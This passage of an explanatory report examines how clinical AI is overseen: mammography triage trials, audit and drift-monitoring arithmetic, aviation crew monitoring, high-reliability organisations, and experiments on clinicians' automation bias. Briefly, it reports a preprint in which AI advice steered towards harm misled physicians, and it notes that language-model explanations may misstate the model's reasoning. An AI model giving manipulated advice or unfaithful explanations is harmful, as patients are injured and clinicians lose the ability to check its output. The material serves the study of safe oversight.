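The evidence of a benefit is stronger for sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that with AI, screening found about 338 cancers and about 82 appeared later, while without AI, it found about 262 and about 93 appeared later. The higher sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing tumours that the next screening round would have caught, and some might never have caused harm. But harmless early changes are unlikely to explain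 the whole gain, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those confined to the milk ducts.

MASAI has two limits as a test of role separation. The software's marks may have helped radiologists as much as its sorting did, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. A radiologist also read every examination. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist must still do the reading.

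### Leaving two-thirds of mammograms unread

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 went further and let the software clear women by itself. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how researchers led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

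| | Two radiologists read everything | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positives | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy was clearly better at detecting cancer, but it failed the trial's test on recalls, which allowed a relative increase of at most 5%, because recalls rose by about 15%. Based on the published rates, it recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or about seven extra recalls per extra cancer. Many screening programmes would accept that ratio. But the AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ and only 10% more invasive cancers, so some of the additional women diagnosed may have received treatment they did not need.

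The overall figures also combine two opposite effects. Only the AI strategy detected 54 of the cancers, all in the third of examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, since an unread examination cannot lead to a detection. The standard strategy detected 24 that the AI strategy missed. Radiologists had read 13 of those with AI support and failed to act on them, and the software had cleared the other 11 alone. Dividing the work therefore saved nearly two-thirds of the reading but missed at least 11 cancers, and the extra detections from AI-supported reading more than offset that loss.

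The results depended on the type of image. According to the abstract of the trial by Elías-Cabot and co-workers, in ordinary digital mammography detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, both rates stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%. Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis images. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis could therefore expect to save time but should be more careful about which images it leaves unread.

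### How to watch cases that nobody reads

The main objection to role separation is that nobody monitors the machine's share. The safety net that Eisemann and colleagues studied can alert a radiologist who overlooks a tumour, but when software clears an examination alone, there is no radiologist to alert. The Córdoba researchers know about the 11 cancers only because two radiologists read those images under the standard strategy. In routine use, no radiologist would read them, and the cancers would go undetected at least until symptoms appeared or the women returned for screening two years later.

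Supporters reply that an organisation can monitor the machine's performance without checking each decision. One method is a random audit, in which radiologists read a sample of the cleared examinations. The difficulty is that misses are rare. If a share p of cleared examinations contains a miss, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one miss:

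n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

In Córdoba, 11 of 19,917 cleared examinations contained a cancer that the radiologists caught, so p was about 0.055%. A programme with that rate would need to audit about 5,400 examinations. Auditing 1% of the cleared examinations, or about 200, would have only about a 10% chance of including one miss. Auditors also miss cancers, and if a single auditor caught 70% of those the two radiologists had found, the required sample would rise to about 7,700.

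One miss is still weak evidence that the software is getting worse. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate had doubled, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the programme would need roughly 16,000 audit readings. That is four-fifths of the examinations the Córdoba software cleared in nearly two years. A large national programme could spread the work across many sites, but a single clinic would lose most of the time it had saved.

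Auditors can reduce the number of readings they need by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. If half of all misses were among the tenth of cleared examinations closest to the threshold, the miss rate there would be five times the average, and about 1,100 readings would probably include one miss. The programme would still need a random sample of the rest, because auditing only borderline scores would overlook cancers in cleared examinations that scored far from the threshold.

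Drift checks are faster because they measure changes in the machine's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of how clinical AI deteriorates after launch, lists signals such as missing data, delays, shifts in the distribution of scores and changes in how often alerts fire. If software normally clears 64% of mammograms but clears 70% of the next 1,000, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a hospital might spot it within days. In London, two weeks were enough to show that Google's AI was flagging far too many women. But a drift check does not show whether the software has become less accurate or the patients have changed, and it can miss a loss of accuracy that leaves the overall scores much the same.

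Only outcome data can answer that question. A screening programme can check a cancer registry for interval cancers among all the women it cleared, without asking radiologists to read anything. How long this takes depends on the field. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals learn within hours or days whether a patient went to intensive care, but may need days or weeks to confirm sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Interval cancers take about two years to accumulate, by which time the vendor may have replaced the software. Small programmes also see too few interval cancers to draw a conclusion. Even in MASAI, which followed more than 100,000 women, the results were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

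These methods are useful only if hospitals adopt them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The finding is hard to verify because Yesil does not say who wrote the review or which journal published it. A hospital may well have had a monitoring committee that a paper about its new software didn't mention, so the review does not establish Yesil's claim that deployment ends oversight.

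Other reviews make the gap plausible, though. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and varied. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, says researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when outcomes arrive late or rarely. A hospital that stops reading low-risk mammograms therefore has to decide for itself how to audit the system and what should trigger action, such as how many missed cancers would make it start reading them again.

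## The view that reliability depends on the whole team

A fifth view is that a monitor can work only as well as the organisation around it allows, because someone must have time to look, know what the decision-maker is supposed to be doing, feel free to object, and get a response. An accurate monitor may still correct few errors if the people it warns do not respond, as Penda Health found before it coached its clinicians.

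### Watching, telling and stepping in

*Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviews 20 years of research and proposes five core components of teamwork. One is mutual performance monitoring, or keeping track of colleagues' work while doing one's own, to catch slips before they do harm. Another is back-up behaviour, which can mean giving a colleague feedback, helping with the task or finishing it for them. The other three are leadership, adaptability and a willingness to take colleagues' input seriously.

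Suppose an anaesthetist who is busy with a patient's falling blood pressure picks up the wrong syringe. A nurse who notices can say so, hand over the right one, or take over preparing the drugs until the crisis passes. To notice the mistake, the nurse must know which drug should come next, so the two need a shared understanding of the task. However, Salas and colleagues warn that a complete overlap in understanding would leave the team with fewer alternative ideas. The nurse must also feel able to speak up, which depends on whether the anaesthetist will take a correction as help or as an insult. A nurse who steps in also leaves other work undone, and unneeded help can make the team's results worse.

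In the formula for residual error, the detection rate, *d*, depends on both noticing and speaking, while *a* depends on the colleague's response. If the nurse notices 80% of errors, mentions 70% of those, and the anaesthetist acts on 60% of what the nurse says, the pair corrects only about a third of the errors. If the nurse noticed every error, the pair would still correct only 42%.

Salas and colleagues present most of these links as propositions for others to test. They admit that monitoring is hard to measure, because a team member who watches closely and sees no errors does nothing that an observer can record. Aviation offers better evidence, since recorders preserve what crews said before an accident.

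### How two pilots check each other

On an airliner, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft. The other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and the flight path, usually handles the radio, and challenges anything that looks wrong. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles on alternate flights, but the captain stays in command, so a first officer who is monitoring may have to correct the captain.

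*A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which crew errors had contributed. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and in 53 of the 70 cases the unchallenged error was one the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident. In 19 accidents, a failure to challenge followed the last causal error, often when the crew had a last chance to avoid the crash.

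Some kinds of error went unchallenged far more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist item | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |

A first officer can point out a skipped checklist item without much risk of an argument, but questioning a decision may sound like questioning the captain's authority. Most of the unchallenged tactical errors were also omissions, such as failing to abandon a landing. With an omission, there is no clear moment to speak up, so the first officer may wait, hoping the captain will act. Errors of awareness may go unchallenged because both pilots misunderstand the situation in the same way.

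In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day flying together. This fits the argument about shared pictures, but the study has no figures on how often crews on safe flights were also new to each other. It also covers only accidents, so it cannot show how many errors monitoring pilots catch on ordinary flights. Investigators also could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet.

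### Standard calls and graded challenges

Airlines have tried to make challenges easier in two ways, the first of which is the standard call. At set points during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If any of them is not, the monitoring pilot calls out the deviation and the crew should abandon the landing. The first officer then has to compare an instrument with a number, which is easier than judging the captain's flying.

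Airlines teach the graded challenge as part of crew resource management, a form of training in teamwork and communication. The literature that the NTSB cites calls its elements inquiry, advocacy and assertion. A first officer worried about fuel might first ask how many minutes remain, then recommend landing now, and finally insist on it. Many airlines also tell the monitoring pilot to take control if the other pilot fails to respond to repeated challenges.

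These rules suit landings because abandoning one usually takes only some fuel and a few minutes, so airlines can tolerate many false alarms. But a surgical team that stopped an operation at every doubt could harm the patient.

The NTSB wanted crews to practise challenging each other's errors in a simulator as well as discuss it in a classroom. It suggested that the flying pilot make deliberate errors so that the other pilot would have something to correct. It also supported regular refresher training, citing research by NASA and the US aviation regulator which found that attitudes tend to revert without it.

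### What is known about the training's effect

O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 evaluations of the training and found large effects on crews' attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. They also complained that many studies reported too little data to calculate an effect size.

Evidence of fewer accidents is harder to find. O'Connor, Jones and McCauley (2012) found that US naval aviators liked the training and generally knew its concepts, but found no good evidence that it had affected the mishap rate between 1997 and 2007. The training may still have worked, because an effect would be hard to detect when serious mishaps are rare and aircraft, missions and crews change over a decade. But an airline or hospital that adopts the training because "it made flying safe" is relying on a claim that these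 studies don't support.

Recordings from accidents suggest that the training may have focused too much on the speaker. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crew members had voiced a safety concern in all but two. This can be consistent with the NTSB's findings, because a crew can raise one hazard and still leave the decisive error unchallenged, or raise it too late. In 1978, for example, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, although members of the crew had mentioned the fuel to the captain.

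Noort and colleagues conclude that speaking up is not enough if nobody listens. Their sample supports this only partly, because it leaves out every flight on which a warning worked, and because the danger may be obvious enough in the last minutes before a crash for almost anyone to mention it. They also found that speaking up and listening changed as airlines introduced the training, but only where power distance was low, meaning that people were less willing to accept inequalities of rank. Training developed in one culture may therefore be less effective in a hospital where junior staff rarely contradict a consultant.

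Research on incidents that crews and other teams survived can partly fill this gap. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, analysed 412 incidents and found that when colleagues engaged with a concern, teams recovered an accurate view of the situation and the incidents were less severe. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, describe good listening as acting on a concern or working out what it means. Poor listening includes dismissal and token engagement. For example, a captain might say "noted" and fly on, much as a clinician might close a pop-up without changing the prescription.

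### High-reliability organisations

After the Three Mile Island accident, a group of researchers that included Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids to find out how some organisations run dangerous technology with few accidents. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld summarised the findings in 1999 as five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff study near misses as well as accidents, and treat a long run without failures as a reason to look harder.
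- Reluctance to simplify. People with different backgrounds offer competing explanations of an odd event, and reviewers argue against the favoured one.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows the current state of the system and keeps asking whether known causes explain what it is doing.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise handling surprises, including with colleagues they have only just met.
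- Under-specified structures, which later lists call deference to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt operations.

Under the first principle, a radiology department would investigate why its software missed a tumour even if a radiologist caught it in time. Under the fifth, a technician who noticed strange scores on images from a new scanner could suspend the software without waiting for a committee.

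### Dietterich's proposal

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organisation. He wants AI systems to continuously monitor their own behaviour, the human team and the environment for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. In this short paper, he proposes the idea as a research direction and doesn't test it.

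To monitor itself, diagnostic software would need to recognise cases unlike those it was trained on and compare its outputs with later results. The hospital would have to supply corrected reports and confirmed diagnoses, which are often stored in separate databases. The hospital would also need a rule for what counts as a near miss, such as a wrong "normal" that a radiologist corrected before the patient left. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends regular audits of data and models, and a repository where users and supervisors can record AI systems' errors and unexpected behaviour. It suggests that the US Air Force create a workforce to maintain AI, as it has for aircraft. A hospital would also need at least a few people to maintain its AI.

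Monitoring the environment means checking whether the conditions the system relies on still hold. In a hospital, drift checks can do part of this. In a power plant's control room, software could compare instruments that should agree. At Three Mile Island, a high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve contradicted the panel light that misled the operators. Software that compared the two could have flagged this if the plant's engineers had thought to connect them.

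Monitoring people is the hardest part. Dietterich thinks AI should detect complacency, reduced attention, overconfidence and hubris, and should be able to halt operations when it does. Reading times, hours on shift and the share of alerts dismissed could give some sign of reduced attention, though a radiologist who reads quickly may just be good at the job. Hubris would be hard to measure reliably. Rauffet describes a method for monitoring the dialogue between two fighter pilots to see whether they still understand the situation in the same way, with the aim of coaching them. A hospital would have to record its staff's conversations to do something similar.

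Halting work also requires a very accurate detector. Suppose staff have a dangerous lapse of attention in 1% of shifts, and the software catches 80% of those lapses but also raises false alarms in 5% of normal shifts. Over 10,000 shifts, it would stop work 575 times, and 495 of those stops would be needless. In an emergency department, the needless stops could do more harm than the lapses. Calling in a second reader or suggesting a break would be a safer response.

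Dietterich's other recommendation, which is easier to follow, is not to deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot become highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time and clear procedures could check each match, but an officer with a body camera facing a possibly armed suspect could not. The same software may therefore be acceptable in the first setting and dangerous in the second.

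### What makes a machine a good teammate

A machine that monitors people must also let people monitor it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that a machine must be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, so that they can redirect it when needed. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, add that people and machines must be able to predict each other and must maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals.

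One example is an autopilot on an aircraft with ice on one wing. The ice reduces lift on that side, and the autopilot compensates without alerting the pilots. The flight seems normal until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control, without knowing why. An observable autopilot would show how much correction it was applying and warn the pilots as the amount grew. A directable one would let the pilots change its task before it reached the limit.

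Klein and colleagues point out that alarms set at a fixed threshold tend to go off too early or too late because they take no account of the situation. A good human colleague can judge whether a captain is too busy to hear about a minor problem. Klein and colleagues also note that a machine that keeps adapting to its user becomes harder to predict, so a hospital might reasonably prefer software that changes only at announced updates.

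Klein and colleagues thought that no machine that existed then or was foreseeable could fully take part in the kind of agreement human teammates make, in which each commits to shared goals and warns the others before dropping out. Language models can now describe a plan in ordinary words and accept a correction, which makes some of this easier, but a clear description helps only if the system then does what it described. The next section covers an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods that tested how nurses perform when the machine assisting them is wrong.

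All this communication takes time. Klein and colleagues list controlling such demands as one of their ten challenges, and a signal as simple as Penda's green tick can help.

### Are the principles drawn only from successes?

Critics object that the researchers chose successful organisations and then described what they had in common. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of high-reliability organisations as ones that run very hazardous systems "at high capacity with very low risk". If a low accident record is part of the definition, an organisation that has a disaster can be dropped from the category instead of counting as evidence against the theory. Organisations that followed the same principles and failed may never have been included in the sample.

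The principles are also loose enough to fit almost any practice. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes software that combines answers from several AI agents by consensus, cites this method as an example of deference to expertise. Yet a majority vote can overrule the member who knows most, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to expertise. Error counts can't show whether a hospital is reliable either, since a low count might mean that the hospital is safe or that it discourages reports.

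Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled (a fault in one part spreads quickly to others). He thought that complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires central control, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives high-reliability theory's reply that organisations can centralise their culture and goals while leaving decisions to people on the spot. This explains how some organisations manage to do both, but it doesn't show that every organisation could.

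A better reply is to test the practices one at a time. An airline can plant errors in a simulator and count how many the crew challenges, and a hospital can randomly assign wards to a new way of reporting near misses. Such tests can contradict the theory, as the naval mishap figures nearly did. Dietterich also mentions the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The US Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on ships of that kind, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. This shows that an organisation can adopt the principles after a disaster, but without a comparison it can't show that they prevented another one.

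### When monitoring becomes surveillance

The second objection is that staff who feel watched will hide their mistakes. Salas and colleagues themselves warn that without trust, people may see monitoring as colleagues "keeping tabs on each other", and that people share less information if they fear looking incompetent. Software makes this worse because it can record every dismissed alert and hurried reading, and managers can search the records later.

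The organisation could then know less than before. Suppose a hospital has 100 near misses a month, and staff report 40 of them. It installs software that finds 20 of the others. If fear of the software cuts staff reports to 15, the hospital learns about 35 near misses instead of 40. It also loses reports that explain why something happened, for example that two drugs had almost identical labels. Software that counts clicks could not supply those explanations.

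Supporters reply that monitoring is less threatening when it is mutual. A first officer who is monitored on one flight monitors the captain on the next, so being corrected is a normal part of the job at every rank. Monitoring is one-way when software scores nurses for a manager who is never scored. On this view, trust means confidence in colleagues' intentions, so people can trust their colleagues and still check their work.

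Another reply is to separate learning from punishment. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than the regulator, and reporting an unintentional violation can protect them from some penalties. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, uses these reports to study crews' failures to monitor. Cockpit voice recorders involve a similar compromise. They record everything, but investigators normally listen only after an accident or serious incident.

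A hospital could apply the same rules to AI by giving individual records to the clinician concerned and only combined figures to managers, with exceptions for deliberate or reckless harm. This would limit some of what Dietterich proposes, because software that halts work when a particular doctor appears complacent would reveal that concern to others. It would also prevent managers from comparing individual clinicians' rates, as managers at Penda did.

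## Whether experts can tell when the machine is wrong

An expert who checks a machine has to notice when its answer is wrong. An expert whose work a machine checks needs the same ability to reject false alarms. Researchers usually test this ability by deliberately giving doctors or nurses wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

### Two forms of automation bias

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. For example, a radiologist might report a bleed because the software highlighted a harmless shadow, or miss a real bleed because the software highlighted nothing.

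Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent. Wrong advice at least gives an expert a specific claim to check, but an expert who gets no alert has to search the whole scan without knowing whether there is anything to find. Most experiments deliberately give participants wrong advice, so they mainly measure errors of commission. A "normal" tag on a mammogram can cause either error, because it is advice and also removes a reason to look closely.

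An expert can accept a wrong answer from a machine without being biased. If software is right about 95% of scans, a radiologist who trusts it on a doubtful one may have made a reasonable decision even if the software turns out to be wrong. The evidence for bias is stronger when people do worse with wrong advice than with none. Heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make bias more likely. Experiments lasting an hour or two cannot measure complacency, a separate problem that develops over long periods of good performance by the system.

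### How far a wrong answer sways an expert

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from a new AI product. The scores used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

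Experience therefore helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. But one might expect such frequent errors to make the radiologists suspicious, which makes the result more worrying.

Clinicians did better with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in only a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. A hospital that records thousands of electrocardiograms could still treat many patients for a condition they do not have.

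Distrusting an AI system may do little to protect experts from its errors. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug, and physicians then decided how many doses to give. Most physicians gave the misclassified patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them. Physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on these results.

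An adversary could exploit the bias. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, with AI advice attached. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Steered advice is a harder test than ordinary errors, because someone who wants to cause harm can choose the mistake that looks most reasonable. The comparison doesn't show how often physicians would have chosen the harmful option without any advice.

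### Why an average can hide the harm

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how nurses respond as an AI system's predictions range from very good to badly misleading. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for one who was not.

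The researchers describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants saw the cases in four ways:

- with no AI assistance;
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- with annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

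Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because it is measured against how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average. The best predictions would widen that gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The worst would nearly eliminate the gap or even reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the patients who were safe.

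The AI performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it. Participants could have corrected the AI on those cases, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge patients whom they would otherwise have judged correctly. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, not that participants were lazy or consciously handed over the decision. Nearly all the participants were students working from records, so the size of the effect among experienced nurses at a bedside is uncertain.

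The researchers call their method joint activity testing. A tester assembles cases on which the machine does well, moderately and badly, then has people work on them with and without the machine. The results are reported separately for each level of machine performance instead of being averaged. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) describes two minimum requirements the researchers draw from this. Evaluators should test people and AI together, and should do so across the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

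Average performance can be misleading because it can hide serious harm in a minority of cases. Suppose a hospital's software gives excellent predictions for 95% of patients, which improves nurses' judgments by 60%, and badly misleading ones for the other 5%, which worsens them by 110%. On average, nurses would do about 50% better with the software. The average effect would stay positive until about 35% of the predictions were misleading, so a hospital that looked only at the average could approve software that made nurses' judgments much worse for a third of its patients.

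A hospital could be right to accept a tool that does more good than harm, but separate results would let it increase the net benefit. For instance, they might show that the misleading predictions mostly concerned patients just out of surgery, which an average would not show. The hospital could then switch the predictions off for that group.

Joint testing is slower and more expensive than running software on old cases, and the researchers admit that no test before launch can cover every way a system might fail. They want testers to check whether the software avoids known failures and whether people can recover from unexpected ones.

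### Rejecting an error without noticing the fault

In the heart-sound experiment, the 48 participants averaged about 81% in the first block of ten recordings, when the AI was right on nine. Schlicker and colleagues then made the AI worse, so that it was right on six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed the trace of a different recording from the one playing, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

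In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and participants' accuracy fell to 58%, which means they rejected 58% of its errors. Random guessing would have rejected 50%. The recordings do not seem to have become harder, because half of the participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly.

Once the AI began to fail, participants using it did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it, so patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the AI off.

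Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. In the harmful-advice preprint, physicians avoided a harmful decision about half the time, but by the researchers' count only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

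Rejecting a wrong answer is therefore different from recognising a faulty system. A physician who overrules the AI on one patient but sees no pattern has no reason to report a fault. Finding such faults is probably a job for systemic oversight, as Schlicker and colleagues also suggest.

The experiment exaggerates some difficulties and leaves out others. Few medical systems would fall from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. Because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness may also have contributed to the decline. But the participants worked in a quiet room with as many replays as they wanted, conditions most clinics can't offer.

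### Poor advice that physicians improved

Some physicians handle bad advice much better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, tested an AI system that recommends how to support the circulation of patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, after five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment.

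Physicians who saw a simple recommendation from the AI chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the AI would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8%. Even if the physicians accepted every good recommendation, they must have replaced at least 36% of the poor ones with an optimal treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation often prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

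This is good evidence that specialists do not simply copy the advice they see, but weaker evidence that the advice helped them, because that depends on how they would have done without it. Physicians without advice varied widely and often chose poorly, so there was room for improvement. The recommendations were also the system's actual output, whereas most of the other experiments used planted errors.

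### Answering before seeing the AI

One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine. In the simplest version, they give their own answer before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in an influential 2021 study. People recruited online made decisions about ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. They followed its wrong advice less often when the design made them think first than when it immediately gave them a recommendation with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues proposed a related approach, in which the AI gives only a partial explanation.

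The heart-sound experiment found no such benefit. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation within them, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, so it is poor evidence that answering first does harm.

One possible explanation is that the participants had an opinion but no good reason to prefer it to the AI's. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. On a yes-or-no question, let m be the machine's accuracy and h the person's. If their errors are unrelated, then:

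chance that the machine is right when they disagree = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If a physician is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 96% of the time, the AI would be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so deferring to it is reasonable. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and the physician should keep their own answer. Answering first gives the physician an opinion, but it does not show which situation applies.

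A rise in disagreements could reveal the AI's errors. In the same example, the physician and the AI would disagree on about three of ten recordings in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. Participants who answered first could see the disagreements increase, but many seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the published accuracy figure led participants to question their own judgment instead of the AI.

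A hospital could use software to record each physician's first answer, compare it with the AI's and alert a safety officer if disagreements became more common. Having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer would then help detect a failing system, even if it did little for the patient being treated. It also takes longer, which a busy clinic might not accept.

The two experiments, one with laypeople and food and the other with medical staff and heart sounds, are too different to show when answering first works. With the German safety net, radiologists also read a mammogram before they see any alert, but PRAIM did not compare this with showing the alert first.

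### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations do not reliably help experts notice when an AI is wrong, even though they might expose faulty reasoning. In the nurse experiment, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone improved judgments when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as the predictions did, but the effect was weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

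This is less surprising given that the explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake. Software that mistakes a shadow for a bleed will highlight the shadow, which makes the mistake look more convincing. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points out a further weakness in language models' explanations. The model generates the explanation as well as the answer, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

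Advice that leaves more of the reasoning to the physician may not help either. Sivaraman and colleagues varied how directive their three kinds of sepsis advice were, expecting less directive advice to keep physicians from relying on the AI too much. Physicians who received one of the less directive kinds chose an optimal treatment in 42.9% of decisions, compared with 56.3% for simple recommendations. Physicians may find a definite recommendation easier to dispute than a range of possibilities.

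A machine's stated confidence can help experts find its errors if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and makes 100 errors. It marks 200 scans as uncertain, and 84 of the errors are among them. A radiologist who closely reads those 200 scans could catch 84% of the errors while reviewing a fifth of the scans. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 marked scans would contain only about 20 errors.

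The other 16 errors may become harder to catch, because each now comes with a high confidence figure. The predictions in the nurse experiment were also percentages, and participants followed them even when the predictions were badly wrong. A confidence figure also reflects only the data the software has. If the software has no record that a patient takes blood thinners, that fact cannot lower the figure.

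### Training on the machine's known failures

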